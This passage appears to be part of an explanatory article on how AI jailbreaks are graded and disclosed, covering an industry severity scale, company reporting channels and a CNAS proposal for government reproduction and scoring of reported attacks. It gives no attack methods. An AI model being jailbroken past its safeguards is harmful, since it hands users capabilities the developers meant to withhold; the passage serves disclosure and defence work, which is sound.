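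The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic co-founded, released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale scores the same four aspects from 0 to 3, and capability gain sets upper and lower limits on the final rating. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. A 0 means ordinary policies and security ratings are enough to deal with the problem, not that the developer can ignore it. The group is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

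A scale is also useless for jailbreaks that nobody reports. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic now runs a channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that lets researchers warn other affected companies and publish once they have agreed on timing. The channel doesn't pay researchers or cover biological or chemical weapons.

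CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for these reports. Officials would reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models, score it, and choose a response, from a simple fix to cutting off public access. In Fable's case, officials would have compared models before the shutdown. Anthropic published its full comparison 18 days after it.
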